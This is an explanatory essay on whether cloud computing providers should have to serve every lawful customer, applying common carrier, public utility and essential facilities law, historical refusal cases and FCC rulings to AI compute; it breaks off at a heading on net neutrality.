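# Should cloud companies have to serve every lawful customer? Common carrier, public utility and essential facility arguments applied to computing power

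## What would it mean to make cloud companies serve every lawful customer?

Cloud computing is the rental of processing power, storage and networking, together called cloud compute, over the internet. Cloud companies supply it from data centres full of servers. Hospitals, banks and tax offices depend on it, as do most AI systems. AI developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train and run their models, and they often rent these chips.

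In most cases, a cloud company may turn a customer away. Some lawyers and policy groups want to put cloud companies under a duty to serve, which is a legal obligation to accept anyone who asks for service and meets reasonable conditions. Railways, telephone companies and electric utilities have long had this duty. Some writers on AI safety instead want cloud companies to stay free to refuse dangerous customers, or want the law to make them refuse.

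### What cloud companies sell

The US government's standard description of cloud computing is Mell and Grance's *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (2011), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to it, customers obtain computing resources themselves, on demand, without dealing with anyone at the provider. The provider pools its machines among many customers, adjusts each customer's share as demand changes, and meters the use. Self-service matters for the argument over refusals because a stranger with a payment card can often have a server running within minutes, before anyone at the provider has asked who they are.

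The dispute is about what Mell and Grance call the public cloud, which is open to the general public. A firm that builds a data centre purely for its own use has no customers to refuse, and *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) leaves such private clouds out of its proposed rules.

Amazon Web Services started the modern cloud business in 2006, Google followed in 2008, and Microsoft joined with Azure in 2010. These three are the main hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* puts their combined share of the worldwide market at 63% in the last quarter of 2025. A newer group of smaller companies, which the trade publication Channel Dive calls "neoclouds", includes CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda. They specialise in renting out GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI.

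Take a hospital that wants an automated assistant to answer patients' questions. It can buy at several levels:

- With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the hospital rents basic computing resources and installs everything on them itself, from the operating system up to the AI model. The model might be an open-weight one, whose developer has published its trained parameters for others to download. The provider looks after the hardware.
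- With platform as a service (PaaS), the hospital builds and runs its own application in an environment that the provider manages, operating system included.
- With finished software, or software as a service (SaaS), the hospital subscribes to a ready-made assistant and can change little beyond the settings.
- With access to a model through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program calls on another, the hospital writes its own application. The application sends each patient's question to a model on the seller's machines and receives an answer.

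The first three levels come from Mell and Grance, who wrote before anyone sold the fourth. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) treats models as a separate layer between the cloud and applications. In practice, IaaS and PaaS overlap, as Ramzanali notes, and the hyperscalers sell at every level.

A provider's power to refuse differs from one level of cloud service to the next. An IaaS customer may run whatever software it likes, and the provider ordinarily sees little of what that software does, so the provider's main decision is whether to accept the customer at all. A company that sells access to an AI model handles every request through that model, so it can decline a single request while keeping the customer.

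The level at which a duty to serve applies also determines who owes it and who benefits. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rents cloud compute from the hyperscalers and sells model access to other developers. A duty that covered only IaaS and PaaS would protect Anthropic as a customer but leave it free to choose its own customers. Such a duty would not have helped Windsurf, a start-up that made an AI coding tool, when Anthropic cut off its access to Claude after reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's chief competitor, might buy the start-up.

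### The default: a provider may choose

A private firm may normally choose its customers, and the same rule applies to cloud companies. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) objects that the law treats these companies "like any other firm" even though so many essential services run on their machines.

A cloud provider's freedom to choose its customers has limits. A provider must honor contracts it has signed, though these usually let it suspend a customer who breaks its acceptable-use policy. Civil rights law also rules out some reasons for refusing a customer. In the United States, a federal statute from 1866 forbids refusing a contract because of race, but federal civil rights law does not protect a customer's political opinions or line of business. Sanctions forbid providers to serve listed people, companies and governments.

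A lawful customer is one whom the provider may legally serve and whose intended use is legal. A duty to serve would cover only these customers, so it would not require providers to serve a sanctioned arms dealer. It would remove or narrow the refusal right, a provider's freedom to reject or cut off a customer when no law requires it to.

### How the law could create a duty

Common carriage is the oldest route. A common carrier is a business that offers carriage to the public and must by law take customers without unreasonable discrimination. *Historical Distortion* (Cherry, 2015) traces the idea to the "common callings" of medieval England, which included innkeeping, ferrying and blacksmithing. Anyone who offered such a service to the public had to serve all who made a reasonable request, at a reasonable price and with adequate care.

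Whether a firm is a common carrier depends chiefly on how it behaves. Under the test that US regulators apply in telecommunications, quoted in a court opinion on FindLaw, the firm must hold itself out to serve all potential users indifferently, and customers must be able to transmit messages of their own choosing. A network in Iowa failed the test because state law limited it to a select group of customers. Firms that choose their customers individually and settle terms with each are private carriers. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on this distinction in *Cellco Partnership v. Federal Communications Commission* (2012), a ruling on mobile networks. A firm can therefore avoid common carrier duties by becoming more selective about its customers. A legislature can prevent this because, as Cherry explains, a statute may impose the same duties on a business that would not have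 them under judge-made law.

Public utility regulation goes further. A public utility provides an essential service under special rules, which may cover service, price, quality and investment. Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* describes the classic American bargain as it applies to electricity. The state gives a company a monopoly territory, and in return the company must serve everyone in it and accept control of its prices and investments. Cherry traces public utility status to the franchise, a grant of government power such as the right to dig up streets or take land by compulsory purchase. The duty to serve comes with the grant, even if the franchise does not mention it.

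A company does not have to be a monopoly to be a utility, though advocates and critics often assume it does. Nie and colleagues, who favour utility status for the cloud, describe utilities as "essentially legal monopolies". Cherry shows that legal history contradicts this. Franchises could be exclusive but did not have to be, and in the early twentieth century American telephone companies were both common carriers and public utilities while competing with one another. A utility did not have to be large either. In 1966 the Supreme Court of North Carolina, in a ruling quoted in a later case on the Caselaw Access Project, gave utility status to a mobile radio telephone business that expected 33 subscribers, because its owner offered to serve all who applied up to the capacity of his equipment. Competition among the hyperscalers therefore does not legally prevent regulating them as utilities,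 though it may still be a good reason not to.

Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, compares the test for which industries qualify to a family resemblance, since there is no fixed checklist. These businesses tend to sell services that others need as inputs, under conditions that weaken competition, such as high switching costs or a market that a few firms can supply most cheaply.

The essential facilities doctrine belongs to antitrust law and has a narrower purpose. An essential facility is an input that a dominant firm controls and that its rivals need and cannot reasonably duplicate, such as the only railway bridge into a city. Antitrust law ordinarily does not punish a refusal to deal, which is a firm's decision not to supply someone. The doctrine makes an exception when the refusal shuts rivals out of a market. The US Supreme Court has never endorsed the doctrine.

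| Route | What triggers it | Whom it protects | What it requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common carriage | The firm offers carriage to the public indiscriminately, or a statute gives it the status | Any member of the public who makes a reasonable request | Service on request, reasonable charges, no unreasonable discrimination | Courts; under a statute, usually a regulator such as the Federal Communications Commission |
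| Public utility regulation | A government franchise, or a statute that covers the industry | The public in the area served | Service to all, often with approved prices, quality standards and control of investment | A public commission, in the US usually a state one |
| Essential facilities | A dominant firm denies rivals an input they need and cannot reasonably duplicate | Rivals only | Access to the input on reasonable terms | Courts and competition authorities |

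Nie and colleagues would have state utility commissions oversee the cloud. These commissions set prices, approve upgrades and write rules for the companies they oversee, according to *The Hidden Regulators*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. An antitrust court, by contrast, hears one dispute at a time, often years after a company refused to deal, and has no staff to supervise the terms on which two companies do business.

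### Serving, equal treatment and price

Separate clauses of the Communications Act of 1934, which governs US telephone companies, require common carriers to provide service on reasonable request, keep their charges "just and reasonable", and avoid unreasonable discrimination between customers. Debates about the cloud tend to conflate these duties because carriers have usually owed all three, but a legislature could impose any one of them alone.

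The *Cellco* case concerned a duty to serve that did not require equal treatment. In 2011 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, ordered mobile companies to offer data roaming to one another, so that a small network's subscribers could get online outside its range. Verizon objected that the rule made it a common carrier, which the statute forbade for mobile data. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because although Verizon had to make a "commercially reasonable" offer wherever roaming was technically feasible, it could bargain with each network separately and give some better terms than others. The court placed the rule in a grey area between common and private carriage and deferred to the regulator's view of it. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so a similar rule for the cloud could be harder to defend in court.

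A law can also require equal treatment without imposing a duty to serve. Under a nondiscrimination rule, similarly situated customers get the same access, price and quality. A provider that turned away every gambling site would comply, because it would be treating gambling sites alike, but it would violate a duty to serve all comers. Ramzanali distinguishes the two and proposes a nondiscrimination rule for customers who seek "lawful and reasonable use" of the cloud. Because that rule covers access as well as price, it comes close to a duty to serve. A provider that hosted one political forum would have to justify turning away another. How close the rule comes depends on which customers count as similarly situated. Two forums with the same software and traffic are identical from an engineering standpoint, but they could be very different if the law lets the provider consider how each handles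 threats of violence.

The state can control prices without imposing either of the others. Cherry recounts *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a state board's power to fix the retail price of milk while accepting that the dairy trade was neither a public utility nor a monopoly. A duty to serve with no control over terms is easy to evade. A provider that normally charges $3 an hour for a GPU could offer an unwelcome customer the same chip at $300. A nondiscrimination rule would block this without officials having to set prices. Full utility pricing requires much more work from the state, because the regulator must examine the company's costs and decide what return its investors may earn.

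### Four applicants

Four invented applicants make the choices concrete. Each asks a hyperscaler for service, can pay, and breaks no law that the provider knows of.

- A rival AI developer wants a large block of GPUs from a hyperscaler that sells competing models. The case is hard because a refusal may protect the hyperscaler's own products or may reflect a real shortage of chips, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.
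- A web forum hosts extreme political speech that is legal where it operates. Here the difficulty is that the provider would be judging lawful opinions, yet may have grounds to fear that some users will act on them.
- A biology start-up wants to train a model that designs proteins for medicines, and the same model could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Any harm would come later and perhaps from other people's use of the model, so the provider would have to judge a risk before there was any offence to point to.
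- A customer who will not prove its identity offers to pay in advance. It may be a dissident with good reason to hide, but without a name the provider cannot check it against a sanctions list or notice that a customer it has already banned has come back.

The essential facilities doctrine could help only the rival developer, because the other three applicants do not compete with the provider. Those three would need common carriage, utility regulation or a new statute. The last applicant also raises the separate question of whether the law should impose a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which would require providers to verify who a customer is before or while serving them, as banks already must.

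### What the two sides want

Supporters of a duty to serve argue that if most online services and AI developers must rent from a few companies, those companies can decide who takes part in the economy and in public debate. The hyperscalers also compete with many of their own customers, which gives them a motive to refuse some customers or favour others. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) bases its case for regulation on concentration at several layers of the AI supply chain. Nie and colleagues also raise a concern about speech, citing Amazon's suspension of the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They argue that private companies should not make such decisions on their own.

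People who think cloud companies should sometimes refuse lawful customers point first to the danger of some AI projects. Training a highly capable AI model takes a great deal of computing power, so a cloud company may be one of the few outsiders able to notice a dangerous project and stop it. Legislation takes years, and a customer can do serious harm with a technology before any law forbids that use. On this view, providers need discretion, or a legal instruction, to refuse customers who are still acting lawfully.

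Both camps accept limits on their positions. Ramzanali and Rajan want neutrality rules for AI models but consider it legitimate to refuse terrorists and criminal groups, and Ramzanali pairs neutrality for the cloud with a know-your-customer rule. A safety advocate can want the biology start-up stopped without wanting a hyperscaler to shut out the rival developer. The camps disagree about whether the company that owns the machines or a public authority should decide when to refuse customers like the start-up, and about how much evidence of danger a refusal should need.

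## When were carriers and utilities allowed to refuse a customer?

For more than three centuries, English and American courts have decided when a business that serves the public may turn someone away, and on what evidence. Inns, ferries, railways, telephone companies and gas works all had a duty to serve, but all could refuse some customers. Sitaraman, in *Deplatforming* (2023), collects the exceptions from the common law, which judges make case by case, and from the statutes that later governed transport, communications, energy and banking. "Deplatforming" here means excluding a person, a business, a message or a kind of behaviour from any infrastructure service. Sitaraman concludes that American law never recognised an absolute duty to serve or an absolute right to exclude, but allowed exclusion for reasons that courts or regulators judged to be good.

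### From inns to telephone lines

*Jackson v. Rogers* (1683), an English case, allowed a customer to sue a carrier who refused to transport goods, just as a traveller could sue an innkeeper who refused a guest. An early exception appears in *Lane v. Cotton* (1701), where an English judge said an innkeeper had to receive all manner of people until the house was full. Joseph Story, a US Supreme Court justice who wrote a standard treatise on the subject, added that the guest had to be able to pay. He also wrote that a carrier could refuse goods that would expose it to extraordinary danger or to "popular rage". That last exception would be broad for cloud companies, since they often reconsider an account because of public anger at the customer.

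*Munn v. Illinois* (1877) settled how far a legislature could go in regulating such businesses. Nine firms acting together fixed the price of storing grain in Chicago, through which the harvest of a vast farming region had to pass. Illinois capped their charges, and the US Supreme Court upheld the cap over two dissents. Chief Justice Waite relied on Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English jurist, for the principle that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. An owner who puts property to such a use must accept regulation for as long as the use continues. Waite did not object that the statute was unlike any before it, because Illinois had extended an old principle to a new and fast-growing business.

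Advocates of cloud regulation can borrow that reasoning, but *Munn* concerned prices, not whether a warehouse must accept every farmer's grain. Justice Field argued in dissent that the public has an interest in almost any business, so a legislature could use the same principle to fix the rent of every house. The Court later moved much closer to what Field feared when it let New York fix the price of milk in *Nebbia*.

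In 1887, ten years after *Munn*, Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act, which made the railways the first industry under federal regulation, according to the National Archives. The Act forbade a railway to charge one customer more than another for a "like and contemporaneous service" under "substantially similar circumstances and conditions", and forbade any "undue or unreasonable preference". By 1920 the amended Act also required carriers to provide transport "upon reasonable request". The qualifying words left room for refusals. Bruce Wyman's 1911 treatise, which Sitaraman uses heavily, records that railways could turn away explosives, passengers carrying bayonets, and anyone trying to leave a quarantine zone.

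Courts extended the duty to serve to telephone companies very soon after the business began. In 1887 a Maryland court required a telephone company allied with Western Union, the dominant telegraph operator, to treat another telegraph company similarly because the law obliged it "to serve all alike". Disputes over disconnected customers soon followed.

### Grounds on which a firm could refuse

Sitaraman sorts the accepted reasons for refusing a customer into three groups: protecting the service itself, preventing harm, and what he calls social regulation, which means enforcing law and public morals by controlling access.

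**Non-payment.** A federal court in Oklahoma recognised in *Denham v. Southwestern Bell* (1976) that a telephone company may use reasonable means to collect an overdue account. Two years later, in *Josephson v. Mountain Bell*, a Utah court limited this power when it stopped the company from cutting off a customer's home telephone over an unpaid bill for a business line. A cloud company that suspended all of a customer's projects over a disputed bill for one of them would face a similar objection.

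Businesses with a duty to serve could refuse customers when they lacked capacity. The classic example is a full inn, but the principle also covers ways of rationing a service that is nearly full. In *Air Transport Association v. Department of Transportation* (2010), the D.C. Circuit upheld a policy that let airports charge airlines more to land at busy times, even though nondiscrimination rules bound the airports and the policy might keep some airlines from landing when they wanted to.

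A utility could cut off a customer who damaged the service. In *Huffman v. Marcy Mutual Telephone* (1909), an Iowa subscriber who shared a line with several other households kept breaking into their conversations and used indecent language. The company disconnected the subscriber after a warning failed to stop this. The Iowa Supreme Court ruled for the company but cautioned that the power to disconnect "ought never to be arbitrarily exercised". A cloud customer whose software attacks neighbouring customers' servers is in much the same position.

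**Harm to other users.** A New Hampshire court held in *Markham v. Brown* (1837) that an innkeeper could shut out a stagecoach driver with a history of fights before he started another. Sometimes a carrier had a duty to refuse. In *Holton v. Boston Elevated Railway* (1939), a very drunk passenger on a streetcar pushed a woman and broke her leg. The highest court of Massachusetts let a jury decide whether the operator had been negligent in letting the man ride. Companies could therefore be sued both by people they had wrongly excluded and by people hurt by someone they should have excluded.

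Some exclusions are meant to prevent harm to society, and the excluded person may pose no danger to other customers. Sitaraman's main examples are the federal no-fly list, which barred about 64,000 people from US airspace in 2021, and the rules that keep money launderers out of banks. Federal law also lets an airline refuse anyone it decides "is, or might be" a danger to safety. In *Cordero v. Mexicana* (1982), a federal appeals court judged the airline's decision by what its staff knew at the time and did not require a thorough investigation first.

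The safety case for refusing cloud customers depends mostly on harm to society, because a customer who trains a dangerous model does not disturb anyone else's servers. Amazon's stated reason for suspending Parler, violent content on the site, also concerned harm to society. But the no-fly list, the banking rules and the airlines' discretion all come from government or from a statute, so they support a law specifying whom providers must refuse much better than they support a provider acting on its own judgment of public danger.

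### Social regulation and racial exclusion

In *Hamilton v. Western Union* (1940), a typical case of social regulation, Western Union cut off a customer who was using its wires to send racetrack information to illegal bookmakers. The company's published terms banned illegal use, but the federal court in Ohio thought it would have had to stop the service even without that ban, since anyone who knowingly helps a scheme to break the law can be prosecuted. A federal statute now requires telephone companies to disconnect a line, after reasonable notice to the subscriber, when a law-enforcement agency notifies them that the line is being used for illegal gambling.

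People in power wanted to keep more than gambling off the networks. Before the Civil War, Southern slaveholders tried to keep abolitionist publications out of the mail, and at one point the postmaster of New York joined them. They argued that the publications could harm society by setting off revolts. A Senate committee proposed letting state law decide what could be mailed, but the proposal failed only after a fierce debate in Congress.

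Legal protection against racial exclusion rose and fell during the nineteenth century. Sitaraman cites the legal scholar Joseph Singer, who found that courts before the Civil War uniformly extended the right of access to people of every race, although Northern courts let carriers segregate passengers. In 1859 an Ohio court ruled for a mixed-race woman whom a city railway had turned away because of her complexion. After the war, state and federal laws guaranteed access regardless of race. As Reconstruction ended, Tennessee and Delaware abolished their public accommodation laws, leaving businesses free to exclude anyone. After the Supreme Court's decisions in the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883) and *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), Southern states moved from permitting segregation to requiring it.

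Racial exclusion therefore spread through both businesses' own choices and legal requirements. This history is a problem for supporters of a broad right to refuse customers, which Tennessee gave businesses, and also for those who would rather have legislatures list the forbidden customers, since legislatures passed the segregation statutes. Sitaraman considers social regulation both inevitable and dangerous, because a society dominated by some animus will write it into both company policy and public law. Later constitutional and civil rights law barred refusals based on race, but it did not settle which lawful activities a network may exclude on moral grounds.

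### Grounds on which a firm could not refuse

A carrier could not refuse a customer out of personal dislike. Edward Pierce's treatise on railway law, first published in 1857, also ruled out refusals based on a passenger's occupation, race, birthplace, politics or religion. Wyman later listed insufficient reasons for refusal, including that a person was "disagreeable", "immoral" or guilty of "slight misbehavior".

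*Brown v. Memphis & Charleston Railroad* (1880) shows how the rule worked and why courts needed it. Railway staff removed a Black woman from the ladies' car, claiming she was a notorious courtesan. The judge told the jury that a carrier must carry "good, bad, and indifferent" passengers, whatever their morals, as long as they behave properly on the journey. Sitaraman thinks the real motive was probably race. The company's lawyers first tried to argue that she had to sit in a segregated car, and turned to her reputation only because the railway had no segregation policy.

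Under these historical rules, a cloud company with carrier duties could not drop the web forum from the previous section just because its staff found the forum's politics repellent, but it could drop it if users were organising violence there and the owner ignored warnings. The rules set no precise line between these cases, and most real disputes would be about where that line falls.

Carriers also could not shut out competitors or favour their own businesses. Courts and statutes applied this rule to telegraph and telephone companies, pipelines and railways. In 1906 Congress went further and barred railways from owning the businesses whose commodities they carried. This is structural separation, a ban on owning both an infrastructure business and businesses that compete with its customers.

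Companies rarely admit to excluding a competitor, so regulators had to examine the reasons they gave. In *Brundred Brothers v. Prairie Pipe Line* (1922), a pipeline accepted oil only in large batches and argued that small ones would mix and contaminate each other. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that enforced the 1887 Act, was not persuaded and noted that the same interests controlled the pipeline and its biggest shipper. It added that a pipeline could be required to make reasonable changes to its operations to accommodate small producers. A hyperscaler that told a rival AI developer it had no GPUs to spare would be making a similar claim, which a regulator with access to the company's allocation records could check.

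### Banning conduct and banning a person

A conduct ban excludes a particular activity, while an entity ban excludes a person or business whatever they are doing. A carrier could refuse a drunk passenger only until he was sober, but it could refuse a known thief at any time. *Hoover v. McChesney* (1897) depended on this difference. The Postmaster General believed that an investment company was running an illegal lottery by post, and ordered the Post Office to stop all mail to the company and its officers. A federal court in Kentucky accepted that the Post Office could exclude fraudulent mail. But it held that cutting off one officer, T.B. Hoover, from all mail deprived him of property without due process, because so much civic and business life depended on the post.

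IaaS providers can rarely use conduct bans because they see little of what their customers run. They usually have to either keep or close the whole account, and closing an account by mistake does more damage than declining a single request.

The timing of a refusal also matters, because it determines how much evidence a firm has. Sitaraman distinguishes refusals that respond to misconduct from those that anticipate it. Past behaviour could justify a refusal in advance, as with the quarrelsome stagecoach driver. Story said in an 1835 case that a steamboat could refuse even a suspected thief. Courts were stricter with telephone companies. A New York court held in *Shillitani v. Valentine* (1945) that a telephone company could not refuse service on "mere suspicion or mere belief" that someone would use the line for an illegitimate purpose, or because the applicant had a bad character.

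A hyperscaler that wanted to refuse the biology start-up would cite the airline and steamboat cases. The start-up, which has no record of misconduct, would cite *Shillitani*. But airlines are usually given latitude to refuse passengers because one who slips past their checks can do sudden and irreversible harm, and the harm from a dangerous pathogen is more like that than like the harm from an illegal bet. The old cases do not settle which analogy applies, so a legislature that imposed a duty to serve on cloud companies would have to specify how much suspicion justifies a refusal.

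A firm can also set conditions that everyone must meet before using the service. Airlines must turn away passengers who refuse a search, whether or not anyone suspects them. Requiring customers to prove their identity before renting a server is a similar condition, so an anonymous applicant could not defeat it by citing carrier history alone. The applicant could still argue that the condition was unreasonable, for instance because a small website poses no danger that a passport check would reduce.

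### Warnings, hearings and ways back

In many of the cases that companies won, they had announced a rule or given a warning before they excluded anyone. The Iowa telephone company had warned its subscriber. In *Commonwealth v. Power* (1844), a Massachusetts railway told an innkeeper to stop pestering passengers at its depot before it banned him. Customers who know the rule and have a chance to comply can often avoid exclusion, and Sitaraman recommends that modern firms put much more effort into announcing rules and giving warnings.

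Under the common law, a customer who had been excluded could sue. Regulators later required companies to run their own complaint procedures. In *Memphis Light, Gas and Water v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a city-owned utility must give customers notice and a chance to object when it cuts them off. People on the no-fly list have far less protection. They can send information to the government for review, but they may never learn all the reasons they were listed or whether the review removed them.

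Few regimes include carefully considered rules for readmitting excluded customers. Sitaraman describes three approaches: the ban can expire after a set time, the customer can show that the problem is fixed, or the firm can readmit the customer under closer monitoring. The third could suit cloud compute, since a provider might restore an account with a cap on how many GPUs it can use. Speed would matter more than it did for most railway passengers, because an online business may fail before a court rules that its provider should not have cut it off.

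### The *Express Cases* and large AI training clusters

The precedent hardest to reconcile with a duty to serve AI developers dates from 1886. Express companies carried money, documents and other valuable parcels across the country, renting space on passenger trains where their own messengers rode with the goods. Under an 1872 contract, for example, Adams Express paid one railway $125 a day for half the baggage car on each passenger train, and after the first year either side could end the contract on thirty days' notice. In 1880 several railways gave notice, and at least one said that it would run the express business itself. The railways would still carry the parcels as ordinary freight, but they would no longer reserve space for the express companies or let their messengers ride along.

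The express companies won in the lower courts but lost in the US Supreme Court. Chief Justice Waite, who had also written *Munn*, reasoned that no railway had ever offered itself to the public as "a common carrier of common carriers". Each express company had negotiated its own contract, and a railway usually admitted only one company at a time. The service required reserved space on trains that had little to spare, special access for loading, and exclusive control by the messenger. Waite concluded that such arrangements had to be "a matter of bargain", because judges who ordered them would have to write the contracts themselves, including the price. The courts would not create such a duty, but a legislature could, as Maine and New Hampshire had already done.

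Justice Miller argued in dissent that express had become a distinct and necessary branch of transport, so railways should serve every express company on equal terms. He said a court could deal with too many companies applying if that happened, and that judges could treat the old contract rates as presumptively fair and correct them later. Miller warned that the majority had left the whole express business "wholly at the mercy of the railroad companies". Most federal and state courts that considered the question had agreed with the express companies, according to Sitaraman, and the decision was controversial from the start.

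A developer that wants to train a large AI model may need thousands of GPUs in one place, joined by very fast networking and reserved for weeks or months. The express companies wanted something close to this: scarce space, exclusive use, and terms negotiated case by case. A hyperscaler could offer the developer ordinary servers at the listed price, but these would not meet its needs, just as the railways' offer to carry parcels as freight did not meet the express companies' needs. The parallel is closer because the hyperscaler has its own AI business. One railway wanted the express trade for itself, and the court did not rule against it for that reason. Waite thought it did not matter who served the public as long as someone did. By that logic, there would be little objection to a hyperscaler refusing the developer if it sold good models of its own.

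The comparison weakens where providers have standardised the product. If a company publishes a price at which any account can reserve a block of GPUs for fixed dates, it is offering that block to the public, and the argument about individual bargains no longer applies. A specially built cluster with its own power supply and a multi-year contract is much more like the express car. Any duty that judges created on their own would probably not cover the largest training runs, but it could cover smaller reserved blocks.

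Arkansas's constitution banned "undue or unreasonable discrimination" in railway facilities, and Missouri's banned discrimination between transportation companies and individuals. The Court held that neither was specific enough to give the express companies what they wanted. A cloud law that promised equal treatment in general terms might likewise leave out reserved capacity, the service that AI developers need most, unless the law mentioned it expressly.

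### Do terms of service take a firm outside carrier status?

Every major cloud provider requires customers to accept an acceptable-use policy. If that alone means the provider does not offer to serve everyone, then no cloud company is a common carrier now, and only a statute could make one a common carrier.

The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted a version of this argument in 2022. It was reviewing a Florida law that declared that social media platforms should be "treated similarly to common carriers" (Bhagwat 2022, *Why Social Media Platforms are not Common Carriers*). The court decided that platforms were not carriers, partly because users must agree to terms of service to join. The Fifth Circuit, reviewing a Texas law the same year, held that generic terms do not affect carrier status. The Supreme Court vacated both judgments in 2024 in a First Amendment ruling that did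 not settle the point.

Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, reaches a result similar to the Eleventh Circuit's but is less enthusiastic about the test. In a 2021 article that Sitaraman quotes, Yoo called "holding out" to the public the most widely accepted definition of common carriage, but objected that companies can easily evade it. In a passage reprinted in *Contemporary First Amendment Protections*, he prefers to ask whether a firm exercises "individualized business and editorial judgment" over what it carries. In *What's in a Name* (2024), Yoo adds that existing statutes do not support classifying social media as common carriers and that a legislature's choice of label has little constitutional significance.

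Sitaraman cites old cases in which firms had both terms of service and a duty to serve. In *Shepard v. Milwaukee Gas Light* (1858), a shopkeeper refused to accept a gas company's conditions of service. The Wisconsin Supreme Court said the company could impose only reasonable rules, and reviewed its terms to decide which were reasonable. The railway depot in *Commonwealth v. Power* had rules of conduct, and Western Union's tariffs prohibited illegal use.

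This is a good answer to the Eleventh Circuit's broadest claim, because a rule against spam that applies to every customer is no more selective than a rule against explosives on trains. But Milwaukee's gas company was a local monopoly and railways were recognised carriers, so both already had a duty to serve. The decisions show that a firm keeps this duty when it publishes rules, but they do not establish what Sitaraman also needs, which is that a firm without the duty acquires it by having mild rules.

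The more useful distinction is between offering standard terms and selecting customers individually. A hyperscaler that opens an account for anyone with a payment card and applies one policy to all looks much like a business holding itself out to the public. The same company looks like a private carrier when its sales staff negotiate a large GPU contract with a customer they have chosen. One provider could therefore be a common carrier for some services and a private carrier for others.

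Even where the duty to serve applied, a court following *Shepard* would examine a provider's terms one by one. Sitaraman notes that the terms for an Amazon messaging service prohibit viruses, lawbreaking and sexually explicit material. The bans on viruses and lawbreaking match grounds for refusal that courts accepted long ago. The ban on explicit material is harder to defend if it covers lawful content that harms no other customer, because it again raises the question of whether customers' morals are a carrier's concern.

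## Could a regulator already declare the cloud a common carrier?

A court can extend the old rules on innkeepers and carriers case by case, but a regulator has only the powers that a statute gives it. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the Communications Act of 1934. The FCC may treat a company as a common carrier only for what the Act calls a "telecommunications service", and renting out servers almost certainly isn't one. The wording in the Act that excludes cloud companies dates back to a decision the FCC made about remote computing in 1971, when hundreds of small firms sold it.

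### The computer utility

In the 1960s many computer scientists expected computing to become a public utility like electricity and the telephone. *The Network Utility* (Werbach, 2011) traces the idea to time-sharing, which divided a mainframe's work into very short slices so that several people could use the machine at once, each with the impression of having it to themselves. They connected from remote terminals over telephone lines. Robert Fano, who led an early time-sharing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared it to an electricity network. Douglas Parkhill's 1966 book on the computer utility described a system that would serve many distant customers, charge them for access, and expand without limit as demand grew. Mell and Grance defined the cloud in similar terms 45 years later.

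People also had an economic reason to expect a utility. Under Grosch's law, a rule of thumb at the time, a computer's performance rose with the square of its cost, so a machine at twice the price would do four times the work. The largest installation would then always undercut smaller ones. People used the same argument to defend AT&T's regulated telephone monopoly. Computer scientists had rejected Grosch's law by the end of the century.

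A refusal to serve helped bring computer services before the FCC. Bunker Ramo, an early computer services firm, supplied stockbrokers with share prices on terminals in their offices. Its 1964 service, Telequote IV, also let brokers place trades and send each other messages. AT&T and Western Union refused to provide the lines it needed. They argued that carrying messages between brokers was a common carrier service, which only regulated carriers could sell. Bunker Ramo replied that messages made up about 2% of the traffic. Western Union then launched a nearly identical service of its own. Bunker Ramo complained to the FCC, but it settled with AT&T and withdrew Telequote IV before the FCC ruled. An AI developer that cannot get GPUs from a hyperscaler with competing models is in much the same position as Bunker Ramo.

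### How the FCC separated transmission from computing

In 1966 the FCC opened a proceeding, later known as *Computer I*, to decide when data processing should come under the Communications Act. More than sixty organisations filed over three thousand pages of comments, and the FCC took five years to reach a final decision.

The FCC decided to leave data processing unregulated because it found the business competitive. According to Werbach, the agency cited estimates of more than 800 service bureaus, more than 5,000 data processing companies that sold spare computer time, and over 1,000 banks that offered processing to their customers. New firms needed little capital to enter.

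The classification mattered because a 1956 antitrust settlement confined AT&T to regulated communications. If data processing had been common carriage, only regulated carriers could have sold it. Once the FCC ruled that it was not, AT&T could not sell it. Other telephone companies could sell it only through separate companies that dealt with the parent at arm's length, a milder version of structural separation. A federal appeals court removed some of these restrictions in 1973 but upheld the basic decision.

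Werbach credits the decision with helping the personal computer and the internet develop outside AT&T's control. Susan Crawford, in CircleID's *Battling Over Clouds*, also thinks it was arguably right, but reports a drawback that the legal scholar Steve Bickerstaff identified in 1999. After *Computer I*, nobody could build a computer utility, because the rules kept AT&T out and everyone else depended on AT&T for lines.

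In 1980, *Computer II* replaced the old categories with "basic" and "enhanced" service, and Congress wrote a version of this division into the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

| Year | What carrier rules cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1971, *Computer I* | Communications | Data processing |
| 1980, *Computer II* | Basic service: plain transmission of what the customer sends | Enhanced service: anything more than plain transmission, including interaction with stored information |
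| 1996, Telecommunications Act | Telecommunications service: sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing it, for a fee and to the public | Information service: offering a capability for storing, processing, retrieving or otherwise handling information via telecommunications |

The FCC originally left computing unregulated because many firms competed to provide it, so a later commission could have reached a different conclusion if the number of firms had fallen. Congress then wrote the FCC's result into a statutory definition. *Common Carriage's Domain* (Yoo, 2018) points out that this definition is purely technological and does not mention market power. The FCC therefore cannot reclassify the cloud on the ground that three companies now have most of the market.

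### Net neutrality and the Sixth Circuit

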